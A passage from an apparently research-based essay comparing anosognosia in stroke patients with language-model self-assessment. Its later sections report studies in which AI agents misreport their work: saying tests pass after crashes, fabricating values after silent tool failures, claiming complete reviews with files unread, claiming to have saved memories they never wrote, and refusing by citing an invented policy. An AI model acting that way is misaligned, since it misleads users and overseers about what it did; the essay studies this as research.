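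Berti's theory may also explain why cold water in the ear can briefly restore awareness. The water stimulates the vestibular system, which senses balance and sends signals to the insula and premotor cortex. A burst of activity there might revive whatever is left of the comparator. This explanation requires the damage to be partial, as does the recovery of awareness that many patients show within weeks. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* treats that recovery as an objection to the idea that the comparator is destroyed.

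Premotor damage does not appear to be necessary for anosognosia. Garbarini and colleagues list premotor damage in only one of the three anosognosic patients in their drawing experiment. The other two had damage further back in the brain, yet they also drew ovals and believed they were using both hands. All three had damage to the posterior insula, which contributes to the sense of the body.

### Making healthy people worse at noticing errors

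Alternatively, the comparator may still work, but the threshold an error must exceed to reach awareness may have risen. In healthy people, only small errors fall below this threshold. If a stroke made the system much noisier and the threshold rose to match, patients might not notice even a complete failure to move.

Catherine Preston and Roger Newport tested part of this idea on 22 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer held the handle of a robot arm and reached towards a target, seeing only a cursor that represented the hidden hand. In one condition, a computer rotated the cursor's path by 2 to 10 degrees left or right, at random, on each of 80 training reaches. In the other condition, the cursor followed the hand exactly. After each kind of training, the volunteers made 56 more reaches with rotations of 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees, and said each time whether they or the computer had controlled the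 cursor.

Participants claimed 68.7% of the movements as their own after noisy training, compared with 62.9% after accurate training (P = 0.008). Their reaching was equally accurate in both conditions, so the noise had changed what they noticed without affecting how well they moved.

The effect is small compared with what anosognosia would require. Across both conditions, volunteers still rejected an average of about 71% of movements that the computer had rotated by 12 degrees, while a patient who claims to have raised a motionless arm is overlooking a far larger discrepancy. The experiment also cannot distinguish the threshold theory from predictive coding, because a brain that assigned less precision, and therefore less weight, to visual feedback after 80 unreliable trials would produce the same result.

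Preston and Newport connect the theory to a patient called GG, who was unaware of his paralysis and of errors he made with his good right hand. When experimenters displaced the visual feedback from that hand, he made crude corrections without noticing that anything was wrong or that he was correcting it. Some mismatch signal must therefore have reached his motor system, but he could not use it to judge his own performance. GG thus counts as a case of monitoring failure even though his comparator was partly working.

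### Beliefs about things other than movement

If patients keep believing that their paralysed arm works because they are bad at revising beliefs, they might also have trouble with tasks that do not involve movement. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier tested this with riddles in *The riddle of anosognosia* (2013). Solving a riddle requires guessing from early clues and abandoning the guess when later clues do not fit. In Kirsch and colleagues' summary, patients with anosognosia were overconfident and inflexible in how they gathered verbal information. A damaged motor comparator does not explain this, because solving a riddle does not depend on signals from the arm. But the finding does not show that inflexibility sustains the false belief about the arm, since a large stroke can impair several abilities at once, and inflexibility may accompany anosognosia without causing it.

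Besharati and colleagues changed what patients said about their paralysis without giving them any information about it. Eight patients with anosognosia and eight who were aware of their paralysis took a sentence-completion test, with praise after the easy items and criticism after the hard ones. Before and after each kind of feedback, they answered questions such as whether they could tie a knot, and then tried it. Criticism, but not praise, improved the anosognosic patients' awareness of their paralysis relative to the aware patients.

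The comparison with the aware patients has limited value, because they were already almost fully aware of their paralysis. The difference between praise and criticism is more informative, but praise always came first in the main experiment, and the researchers reversed the order with only two extra patients. If the effect is real, the anosognosic patients already had evidence of their paralysis but gave it too little weight until something made them doubt themselves.

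Other findings suggest that patients have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it to themselves. In a test that Beccherle and colleagues describe, patients saw pairs of drawings of everyday tasks, one task needing one hand and the other needing two, and judged the difficulty of the actions as well as healthy people did. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou report that Marcel and colleagues found some patients who claimed they could walk as well as ever but said the examiner would have difficulty if he were in their present state.

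Patients can also be aware of one disability and unaware of another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* cites a study of 57 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew they were weak on one side but not that they had neglect, and two knew about the neglect but not the weakness. This is easier to explain if separate systems monitor separate abilities, though the two-factor reply about patients who deny a paralysed arm but admit a paralysed leg applies here too.

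### Three estimates on two sides of the table

None of these studies measured a patient's belief about an ability both before and after a failure. Kirsch and colleagues designed their motor belief-updating task to do this. They recruited 26 patients from seven London stroke wards, all paralysed on the left and within four months of a first right-hemisphere stroke. Eleven had anosognosia and 15 did not. The groups differed little on tests of memory, mood and general cognition, although the anosognosic patients did somewhat worse on one test of neglect.

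Each patient sat at a table with an object for a two-handed action, such as a pair of gloves, a shirt to button, or a knife and fork for pretending to cut a steak. The experimenter placed the object 30 cm to the left or right of the patient's midline. The patient rated how well she could perform the action in her current state, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely well"), and then had up to a minute to try. Next she rated how well she had done it and, immediately afterwards, rated again how well she could do it. She also stated her confidence with each rating. After a break of at least 20 minutes, she repeated the procedure with a different object on the other side.

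Every action needed the paralysed hand, so it was impossible on both sides of space, and only the location of the failure differed. Because neglect affects the left side, Kirsch and colleagues expected the patients to be worse at noticing failures there and to learn less from them.

Before the attempt, the patients with anosognosia rated themselves much higher than the others did, and equally high on both sides. Afterward, most of them lowered their ratings (P = 0.002), so they evidently knew the attempt had gone badly even though nobody had told them. But one patient gave a higher rating after failing on the left, and two did after failing on the right, though one of those two had started from a low rating. Patients lowered their ratings as much for failures on the left as for failures on the right, contrary to the researchers' first expectation. The severity of a patient's neglect was also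 unrelated to how far the rating fell.

The two sides differed in the third rating, when patients made a new prediction. On the right, most patients' new predictions stayed close to their ratings of the attempt, and only three patients raised them. On the left, most patients raised them again, and the average new prediction was higher than the average rating of the attempt (t(10) = −3.87, P = 0.003). Only three patients gave the same rating both times on the left, and only two had recognised their disability and learned from it. The gap between the second and third ratings depended on the side (P = 0.040), though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the rise on the left.

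One patient said they could put on gloves but "just could not do it now", adding, "If we were at home, this would be no problem". A damaged comparator alone cannot explain why the patient admitted the failure but treated it as limited to that occasion.

### What the neglect-weighted model adds

Kirsch and colleagues then tested whether the Bayesian update rule predicted the third rating from the first two, using either stated confidence or the severity of neglect as a proxy for precision. For each anosognosic patient and each side, they subtracted the model's prediction from the patient's actual rating and tested whether the errors differed from zero.

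The table gives the P value for each test and a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the model makes a consistent error than if it does not. A Bayes factor near 1 means the data are about equally probable in both cases.

| Model | Object on the right | Object on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by stated confidence | P = 0.383, Bayes factor 0.34 | P = 0.042, Bayes factor 1.80 |
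| Weighted by neglect | P = 0.169, Bayes factor 0.94 | P = 0.674, Bayes factor 0.46 |

Only the confidence-weighted model failed significantly, and only on the left, but the evidence for this was weak (Bayes factor 1.80). A direct comparison of the two models on the left gave stronger evidence, with smaller errors for the neglect-weighted model (P = 0.008, Bayes factor about 7).

The neglect-weighted model adds an explanation of why a patient might notice a failure but not learn from it. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that patients with neglect can still register an error when someone points it out, but that neglect makes the error seem too unimportant to affect their general beliefs about themselves. Patients would also be unable to report this, because their stated confidence does not reflect the weight the brain gives to the evidence. If this is right, the second deficit could be a fault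 in attention, and not necessarily the fault in reasoning that the two-factor account proposes.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks. If the neglect scores run from 0 to 100, the neglect-weighted model gives a failure a weight of only about 0.02 for a patient with a score of 50. If she rated herself 8 before the attempt and 1 after it, the model predicts that she will still rate herself 7.9. It therefore predicts almost no learning for anyone with more than slight neglect, whereas the confidence-weighted model predicts a fall to 4.5 for a patient who is equally confident in both ratings. On the left, where patients learned little, the neglect-weighted model could fit better because it predicts little learning for nearly everyone, whether or not patients with worse neglect learned less. A third model that gave every patient the same small weight would have been a useful check.

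The model also uses a single neglect score for each patient, so it gives the same weight to failures on the left and right sides of the table. It therefore cannot explain the main finding, that the same patients learned more on the right. That would require a separate measure of attention for each side.

### How far the study reaches

Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. It had 11 anosognosic patients, and only ten were included in the tests involving the right side. Each patient attempted one action on each side, so a single careless rating could affect the result. The two sides also had different objects. The researchers varied which object went on which side and the order of the sides, but they had too few patients to balance everything. They did not track patients' eyes or restrict their view, so a patient could have turned to look directly at the object on the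 left.

The most serious problem is with the comparison group. The 15 patients without anosognosia knew that they could not button a shirt and rated themselves close to 0 from the start, so their ratings could hardly fall after a failure. The researchers therefore concentrated on differences between the two sides in the anosognosic group.

As a result, we do not know how much a person with normal belief updating would raise his rating again in the same situation. One failure need not outweigh long experience, so part of the rise on the left could be reasonable. A better comparison would use people without anosognosia who fail at something they sincerely but wrongly believe they can do.

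The difference between left and right is more convincing because each patient is compared with himself, but it is only a difference in the degree of the disorder. Kirsch and colleagues note that unrealistic beliefs were present on both sides, and the patients were still anosognosic when the gloves were on their right.

### The three disconnected networks

If both explanations are partly correct, patients should have damage to both the systems that control movement and those that maintain beliefs about the self. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, looked for such damage in 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and a severely weak or paralysed left arm, 95 with anosognosia and 79 without. They drew each patient's lesion on a standard brain and used maps of the nerve-fibre bundles in healthy brains to estimate which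 connections it had cut. They adjusted for age, lesion size, neglect, memory span and time since the stroke.

Anosognosia was associated with damage to three networks:

- The premotor loop links the pre-supplementary motor area with the striatum (a group of cells deep in the brain) and the inferior frontal gyrus. Pacella and colleagues connect it with monitoring movements and learning from failed ones.
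- The limbic system, whose connections run through a bundle called the cingulum, contributes to emotion, memory and thinking about oneself. They connect it with patients' more general beliefs, such as what they say about why they are in hospital.
- The ventral attentional network runs between the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. It helps people notice what matters, including, presumably, signs that an arm is paralysed.

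Adding the disconnection of any one of the four fibre bundles involved to a model based on clinical and demographic information made the data at least 180 times as probable. The evidence for each of three grey matter areas was much weaker, with Bayes factors between 1.2 and 3.2, but the evidence for the three together was much stronger than for any one alone. The best model included all four bundles and the damaged grey matter. Pacella and colleagues concluded that the syndrome arises only when a monitoring deficit combines with deficits in attention and belief updating.

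This favours both accounts together over either one alone, but the study did not test patients' monitoring or belief updating, so the functions of the three networks come from other research. A region may contribute to several abilities, so damage to the premotor loop does not prove that a patient's comparator has failed. The model also describes the whole group, so all three networks could help to predict anosognosia even if some patients denied their paralysis because of damage to one network and others because of damage to another. Such a mixture is likely because the diagnosis covered both patients who admitted their paralysis after a demonstration and patients who never did.

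The connections were also estimates. Most of the scans were CT scans, which do not show the full extent of a stroke, and the researchers did not measure the patients' own fibres.

Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used the same method to estimate disconnections in different patients, comparing 28 anosognosic patients from published reports with 35 stroke patients who had motor impairments but no anosognosia. No region was damaged more often in the anosognosic patients, and the pathways that carry motor commands were disconnected to a similar extent in both groups. Outside the motor system, the anosognosic patients had more disconnection, including around the insula, the prefrontal cortex and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes.

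The two studies agree that damage to the motor system does not fully explain anosognosia, but the second, by Monai and colleagues, is weaker evidence. They had to trace most of the anosognosic patients' lesions from pictures in journals, some of which showed only a slice or two of the brain. They also could not control for neglect, which 22 of the 28 anosognosic patients had, compared with 12 of the 35 others. Some of the extra disconnection may therefore be related to neglect rather than anosognosia.

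Smaller studies link lesions to changes in belief more directly. In Besharati and colleagues' experiment, patients with damage to the insula and the putamen, part of the striatum, changed their minds least after criticism. Kirsch and colleagues found that patients who made high predictions after a failure on the left tended to have damage to the insula and to the fibres of the attentional network. They call this analysis exploratory because it included only 26 patients and they had to use a lenient statistical threshold, but it is the only one of these lesion analyses that used a rating given after a failed attempt.

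### How patients differ

Individual cases suggest that some patients have mainly one of the two failures. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a woman with severe anosognosia while they asked about her paralysis and told her to reach for an examiner's hand. When she watched the recording, she became aware of her paralysis at once, and the change was permanent. If her ability to revise beliefs had been badly impaired, one film should not have been enough. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that it helped because she watched it while she was not trying to move, so she had no intention that could override what she saw. Her case fits a monitoring failure well, though she later said that she had kept hoping she could move, and her mood became much worse once she knew.

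NS, a 27-year-old man, had been anosognosic for over a year after a severe head injury that damaged both frontal lobes. When Cocchini and colleagues asked him to lift his paralysed arm and leg, he strained hard and seemed surprised by the result, saying "oh, dear me, it's not moving". He noticed the failure, but the awareness did not last. His injury was not a stroke, so he may not be typical of stroke patients.

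Temporary anosognosia can disappear as soon as a person notices that the arm doesn't move. Adair and colleagues produced it in four people before epilepsy surgery by injecting a barbiturate that briefly put part of the brain out of action. Three of them became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move the arm, and the fourth did once they could also see the arm. This makes it plausible that a patient who lacks only information about the arm will stop believing it works when that information arrives.

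Treatment studies also suggest several causes. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that some treatments have lasting benefits, while others have brief effects or hardly any. Methods that let patients discover their own errors, and those that use video, seem to work best. Under the update rule, a patient who gives each error a small weight would improve gradually after repeated errors. Slow repair of monitoring could produce the same pattern, so researchers need to record how patients rate each attempt to tell the two explanations apart.

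Monitoring failure is well supported in patients who claim to have moved. Several experiments show that such patients plan movements of the paralysed arm, and the false-hand experiment shows that trying to move can make them disregard what they see. But the samples were very small, and none of the experiments shows that a monitoring failure alone can sustain the belief for weeks. Belief-updating failure has better support in patients who admit a failed attempt and then predict success, as most of Kirsch and colleagues' patients did on the left.

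The number of patients in each group is uncertain. Most of those 11 patients lowered their ratings after failing, but in the first days after a stroke, over half of Vocat and colleagues' patients still overrated an attempt just after making it. The figures are not directly comparable, because a patient can lower his rating and still overrate himself. He may also have both failures, with enough feedback to doubt the attempt a little but too little flexibility to doubt his ability. None of these studies gave the same patients both a test of monitoring, such as the false hand, and a task with all three estimates, so the overlap between the two failures has so far only been inferred from lesions and separate groups.

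## What each explanation would mean inside a language model

Both explanations assume that a person intends a movement, predicts its result, gets feedback and compares the feedback with the prediction. To apply them to a language model, we have to find a counterpart for each step in how the model writes text. Some steps have a plausible counterpart, others have one only at the level of a whole task, and a few have none.

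### Intention and prediction

After post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, language models seem to settle on a subject before they start writing, even though they write only one word, or piece of a word, at a time. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They told it to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the model had written the whole answer itself, it correctly said so. They then replaced the numbers it had stored for the request with those it would have stored for "Describe haggis", and the model falsely reported that the beginning was not its own. This worked for all eight subjects they tried, though sometimes only when they made the swap at the right moment. The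 stored numbers therefore act somewhat like an intention, which the model can compare with what it wrote.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put an unrelated word such as "bread" into a Claude model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But when he added a representation of bread to the hidden states from before the answer, the model was more likely to claim that it had intended the word. Adding it after the answer did not have this effect, so the model must have drawn on its earlier state as well as the text. Lindsey warns that such abilities are highly unreliable.

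A language model also makes predictions, but they cover less than the forward model's. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, which predicts the word but not what the word will achieve. When a woman lifts a cup, predicting that the cup will rise is part of making the movement. A language model can choose the next word of a program without predicting whether the program will work, although it may form such an estimate and will give one on request. For a whole task, then, the closest thing to the forward model's prediction is the prior estimate.

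### Comparison

G. and Lindsey found a signal that resembles a comparator's output. A model's hidden states represent how surprising the latest word was, given the model's own prediction. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the word's probability. If a model expects a test to print "passed" with a probability of 0.9 and "failed" with a probability of 0.1, "passed" has a surprise of about 0.1 and "failed" about 2.3. When they altered the hidden states to represent greater surprise, the model became less certain about the next word, so the signal affects the model's predictions.

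However, this signal detects unexpected events, and some errors are expected. If a model predicts that its code will fail, the failure won't trigger the signal. A wrong date that the model wrote confidently won't trigger it either, because the model predicted that date. Heilman's patient is in a similar position, since his comparator works but has no prediction to compare with what happens.

The model also doesn't seem to use the surprise signal when it reports on its own writing. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of their swap that affected this signal, the model's report did not change. The rest of the swap had the full effect, and it still worked when they applied it just before the model assessed its answer. So one process runs all the time and affects the model's predictions, while another makes a comparison when the model has to report on itself. Healthy volunteers show a similar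 split when they correct a hand movement without knowing it. But G. and Lindsey tested one older model with short requests, and they do not know how the process works in an agent whose context is full of files and tool results.

Judging whether an answer is true requires another comparison. If the only measure of an answer is the probability that led the model to choose it, the chosen answer will always look best, and the model can never find its own mistake. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, therefore looked for a separate evaluation made after the answer is complete. They compare it to recognising that an answer is wrong without being able to recall the right one. They found evidence of this evaluation, but their main model still endorsed 68% of its wrong answers when it had to check them.

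### Feedback

A model always gets its own text as feedback, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. This text is poor evidence of success, because it consists mostly of words the model had predicted. *Anosognosia in LLMs* tested whether models could detect compression of their weights, the numbers set by training, from their own answers. Showing them the answers did not help, because the text contained almost no trace of the compression. By contrast, the woman who became aware of her paralysis when she watched herself on film could see that her arm did not move.

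An agent also gets feedback from its tools, which can contradict it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts, such as a bank balance, that it could get only from a tool that always failed. When the tool returned an error message, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the main prompt. When the tool reported success but blacked out the value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. Some repeated the unusable value as if it were the balance, and others refused the request by citing an invented policy. The model reported failures that were stated in an error message, but often did not report those it had to infer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) warns that a model may claim success even when the failure is visible, for instance by saying "the tests pass" after the program that runs them has crashed.

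Test results are the clearest feedback because they show whether the attempt worked. A user's correction is harder to interpret. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that a model that appears to respond to correction may only be accommodating the user, because training on human ratings rewards answers that people like. A model may reply "You're right, I can't do that" without having learned anything about its ability, especially if it would also have agreed with a mistaken correction. Doctors face the same problem when a patient agrees that his arm is paralysed just to end the conversation.

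### What has no counterpart

Nothing in a language model corresponds to the paralysed arm. When a model selects a word, the word appears, and no muscle can fail to carry out the command. A model can fail only in what its words are supposed to achieve, such as fixing a bug or stating a fact. The closest equivalent to an involuntary movement is an answer that someone else has begun for the model, though that is more like an examiner lifting the patient's arm.

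Models also lack proprioception. A healthy woman's arm sends signals about its position whether or not she tries to get them, but an agent that never runs its tests gets no information about whether its code works. A model can therefore miss an error because it didn't run a check.

Finally, most models have no equivalent of a patient's life before the stroke. A patient's belief that he can move his arm used to be true, and the accounts of anosognosia try to explain why it persists after the stroke. A model that overestimates its programming ability may never have been any better at it, so the origin of the belief also needs explaining. Compressed models are a partial exception, because they may have lost abilities that the original model had.

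### Four places where self-assessment can fail

Suppose a coding agent has failed to fix a bug. Its self-assessment could go wrong in four places.

| Where it fails | Information inside the model | Claim about this attempt | Claim about next time | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error signal | Nothing marks the attempt as a failure | "I fixed it" | "I can fix bugs like this" | Monitoring failure |
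| Signal does not reach the self-report | Something marks the failure but does not affect what the model says | "I fixed it" | "I can fix bugs like this" | Monitoring failure |
| Admission not carried over | Something marks the failure, and the model reports it | "That didn't work" | "I can fix bugs like this" | Belief-updating failure |
| Correct assessment not stated | Accurate estimates of the attempt and of the ability | "I fixed it" | "I can fix bugs like this" | Neither |

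Only the failure to carry over an admission looks different in a transcript. The other three produce the same words, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model or from its other behaviour.

An error signal may be missing because the model has no evidence of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents in a simulated set of personal apps that read the data, changed nothing and then said they had finished. Agents can also have the evidence and miss what it implies. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files. The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

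Smyth and colleagues count a claim as an overclaim only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, but the agent may not have detected the contradiction. The context shows which files the agent opened. To notice that it skipped a file, the agent has to compare them with the files it was supposed to read. If it never does, it has evidence of the gap but no error signal, much like a patient who does not look at his arm.

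In other cases the signal exists but does not reach the self-report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that small models, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Internal measures distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better, so the paper calls this a "readout failure". By the definition used for patients, it is a monitoring failure, because monitoring requires a signal that can be used to judge oneself. The patient GG had the same kind of failure, since his motor system corrected errors he could not report. A predictive-coding theorist could describe it as a low weight on lower-level evidence, but it would still come before any revision of the general belief.

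An agent that admits a failure but keeps its general claim has a belief-updating failure. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of fixing a bug, afterwards puts the chance that its fix worked at 10%, and then gives itself 75% for the next bug of the same kind. Its estimate fell by 5 points out of a possible 70, an update weight of about 0.07. The agents that blamed poor results on the settings did something like this, and so did the patient who said he could manage the gloves at home. But if the agent usually fixes three out of four such bugs, 75% is the right estimate and the excuse is a good one. A small update weight is a fault only when the original estimate was badly wrong.

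A model may also have an accurate estimate and not state it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in hard exams. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model would do better to abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models, which score answers during training, inherit human raters' preference for confident answers.

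Neither explanation of anosognosia covers a model that has registered its error and revised its estimate but still makes a false statement. A patient who knew that his arm was paralysed and hid it so that he could go home would give the same answers as an anosognosic patient, but he would not have anosognosia.

It is hard to show that the accurate estimate exists. If it does, it should affect more than what the model says, such as which tasks it accepts. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the stated ratings predicted those choices quite well, so there is little reason to suspect a hidden estimate. A result from Sethi and colleagues is harder to interpret. When they required the model to write OK or FAILED before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction may have made the model check the tool's output, which would mean monitoring was the problem. Or it may have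 let the model state a failure it had already registered.

### Within a conversation and between conversations

Within one conversation, a model's earlier attempts and their results are part of its input, so it can take them into account. Because its weights do not change, it has no information about them in the next conversation unless some record carries over.

Suppose a model rates its ability at 8, fails, rates the attempt at 1 and, with an update weight of 0.8, lowers its estimate to 2.4. In a new conversation it will rate its ability at 8 again. Someone who saw only the opening claim of each conversation would think that the model had not learned, when it had learned quickly each time but the lower estimate did not carry over. Repeated overclaiming between conversations is therefore evidence of a belief-updating failure only if the new conversation includes a record of the earlier failures.

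Some systems have a memory tool for this purpose, but models also overclaim about memory. *Empty Commitments* (2026) reports tests in which 10.4% of responses from models with a memory tool said that a preference "has been saved" when the model had written nothing to memory. Without any tools, 37.2% of responses contained a promise the model could not keep, so "I'll remember that next time" can itself be a false claim about ability.

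Patients have no such clean break, because the brain changes while they are trying to move and some of the change lasts. If a patient admits at ten o'clock that his arm did not move and denies it at eleven, he may have forgotten the attempt, or he may remember it but discount it. Fotopoulou mentions an older proposal that some patients discover the paralysis and then forget the discovery. Kirsch and colleagues made forgetting less likely by asking for the new prediction immediately after the patient had rated the attempt, but that cannot show what he will believe the next day. With a model, researchers can continue the conversation or start a new one, and they know which information the model has lost.

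### Is there a belief to revise?

One objection is that a language model has no beliefs about itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount what models say about their experience and thinking. First, models learn from human texts full of such descriptions, which need not have any link to the model. Second, on the role-play account of Murray Shanahan and colleagues, a model acts as a character, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. The same doubt applies to claims of ability. A model may say "I can fix that" because a helpful assistant typically says so, just as an actor playing a surgeon says he can operate. If that is the only reason, a model that keeps overclaiming is not failing to revise a belief.

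The functional reply is that the comparison needs only a state that represents the model's chance of success, changes with evidence, and affects what the model says and does, not a belief like a person's. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines awareness as a capacity to represent and reason about one's own states and abilities, and sets consciousness aside. Lindsey requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes were different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, may do so only because training taught it to. The self-report in the "bread" experiment meets the requirement, since changing the earlier state changed the report.

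In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a model's correct inference about its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, as a minimal example of introspection. They do not accept a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing. Lindsey would not call the temperature inference introspection if the model made it by reading its own output, because he requires an influence that runs inside the model. This condition is stricter than necessary for overclaiming. A patient who concludes from looking at his arm that it is paralysed does not have anosognosia, and a model that lowers its claim after a failed test has revised it in the relevant sense.

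The functional reply is weakest for the models that look most like severe cases. If a model's claim of ability stays the same regardless of the evidence, its update weight is 0. An extremely firm belief would produce a weight of 0, but so would a stock phrase. To call the claim a belief, we need to see it vary with something. For example, the model might claim less ability on harder tasks, or its claims might predict which jobs it accepts.

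A grounded report can still include made-up details. When Lindsey's model accepted "bread" as its own word, it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. His experiment concerned a single word, so it does not show that a claim such as "I am good at programming" depends on a state that represents programming ability.

The state might also belong to the character rather than to the model as a whole. G. and Lindsey found that Llama predicted its own text most confidently when it both wrote and read as the default assistant, and less confidently when it switched characters between writing and reading. They suggest that post-training ties a model to the assistant more closely than to other roles. Even so, a model playing a novice might give a lower estimate of its ability than the same model playing an expert. Researchers therefore have to use the same character for the prior and posterior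 estimates, or they may mistake a change of role for learning.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that even reliable self-reports are not yet commitments that a speaker has to justify or withdraw when challenged. A patient who insists he can walk is making such a commitment, and his family can hold him to it. If the argument is right, a model's claim is not an assertion in the full sense, but researchers can still measure whether it changes after a failure.

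## Asking models to rate themselves before and after a task

Kirsch and colleagues asked stroke patients to predict how well they would do a task (a prior estimate), to judge afterwards how well they had done (a retrospective estimate), and then to make a new prediction (a posterior estimate). Experiments with language models have mostly collected only two of the three. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, collected prior and retrospective estimates from people and chatbots playing the same games. Barkan and colleagues collected prior estimates and then a series of new predictions, telling the models in between whether they had succeeded.

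### Guessing sketches and answering trivia

Cash and colleagues ran five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, using the free public versions of each chatbot. In two of them, people and chatbots predicted the results of American football games and the winners of the Oscars. They gave an overall estimate only after making their predictions, so there is no earlier rating to compare it with. They also could not have noticed a mistake, because the games and the ceremony had not yet taken place.

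The other three studies collected estimates before and after the task. In a sketch game, 164 people guessed what 25 hand-drawn pictures showed. The first five were for practice, and the players learned the right answers to those. They then predicted how many of the remaining 20 they would get right, guessed those without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. ChatGPT and Gemini each played 30 times.

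The two trivia games followed the same pattern, with 110 people in each and 100 runs of each of four models. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The second game used unpublished facts about a single university, so nobody could look up the answers.

| Game | Player | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
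|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| General trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University trivia (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
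| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini and ChatGPT overestimated their scores in all three games, and neither lowered its estimate after playing. In the sketch game, Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten of 20 pictures, recognised fewer than one, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. ChatGPT did as well as the people in that game, but its estimate rose by almost three sketches while theirs fell slightly. In the trivia games, ChatGPT's estimate hardly changed, though it was too high by more than three questions in one game and more than six in the other.

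Claude Sonnet also raised its estimates, which had started too low. Its new estimate was closer to the truth in the first trivia game but too high in the second. Only Claude Haiku lowered its estimate in both games, by 1.1 and 0.6 questions.

Nobody told the players how they were doing, so a high estimate afterwards looks like a monitoring failure. But the players also rated each guess separately, and in the sketch game ChatGPT's ratings separated its right guesses from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, about the same as the 0.79 for people. The model's ratings therefore already contained some information about which guesses were wrong, yet its overall estimate still went up. The ratings may all have been too high, or the model may not have used them when estimating the total.

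Haiku's case is the reverse. In the first trivia game its ratings of individual answers had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, yet its overall estimate fell towards the truth. It is therefore very unlikely to have lowered the estimate because it noticed particular mistakes. The same is true of the people, whose AUROC was 0.50. Their estimate fell to 9.7 correct answers, below the 11 expected from flipping a coin. A fall in the estimate after a task is not good evidence of monitoring unless the ratings of individual answers also pick out the wrong ones.

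Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use cues that models lack, such as how easily an answer came to mind. They conclude that models lack the capacity to learn from their own experience. The experiment does not justify this conclusion, because in the main round the models had only their own guesses and no results to learn from. It tested whether they noticed errors, and it provides little evidence of how they would have responded to errors they knew about. Repeated runs of one chatbot also tend to give similar answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so 100 runs are much weaker evidence than 100 people.

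A model's estimate might also rise because the answers are its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes asking models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between about 198% and 315% when each option was presented as the model's own answer, and between about 135% and 243% when it was presented as the user's. By the end of the sketch game, the conversation contained 20 guesses attributed to the model, which may have been enough to raise its estimate.

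But this cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge code written by different models. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than another model's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both judges were overconfident regardless of which model had written the patch.

### Predicting success on 1,140 programming tasks

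Barkan and colleagues wanted each model to predict its performance on a problem before working on it. Reasoning models work privately before they answer, so they could solve a short problem before giving their prediction. The researchers therefore switched this reasoning off. In the prompt, they told each model not to solve the problem and warned that failing it later would be "a very costly mistake". They tested separately whether the model could solve the problem.

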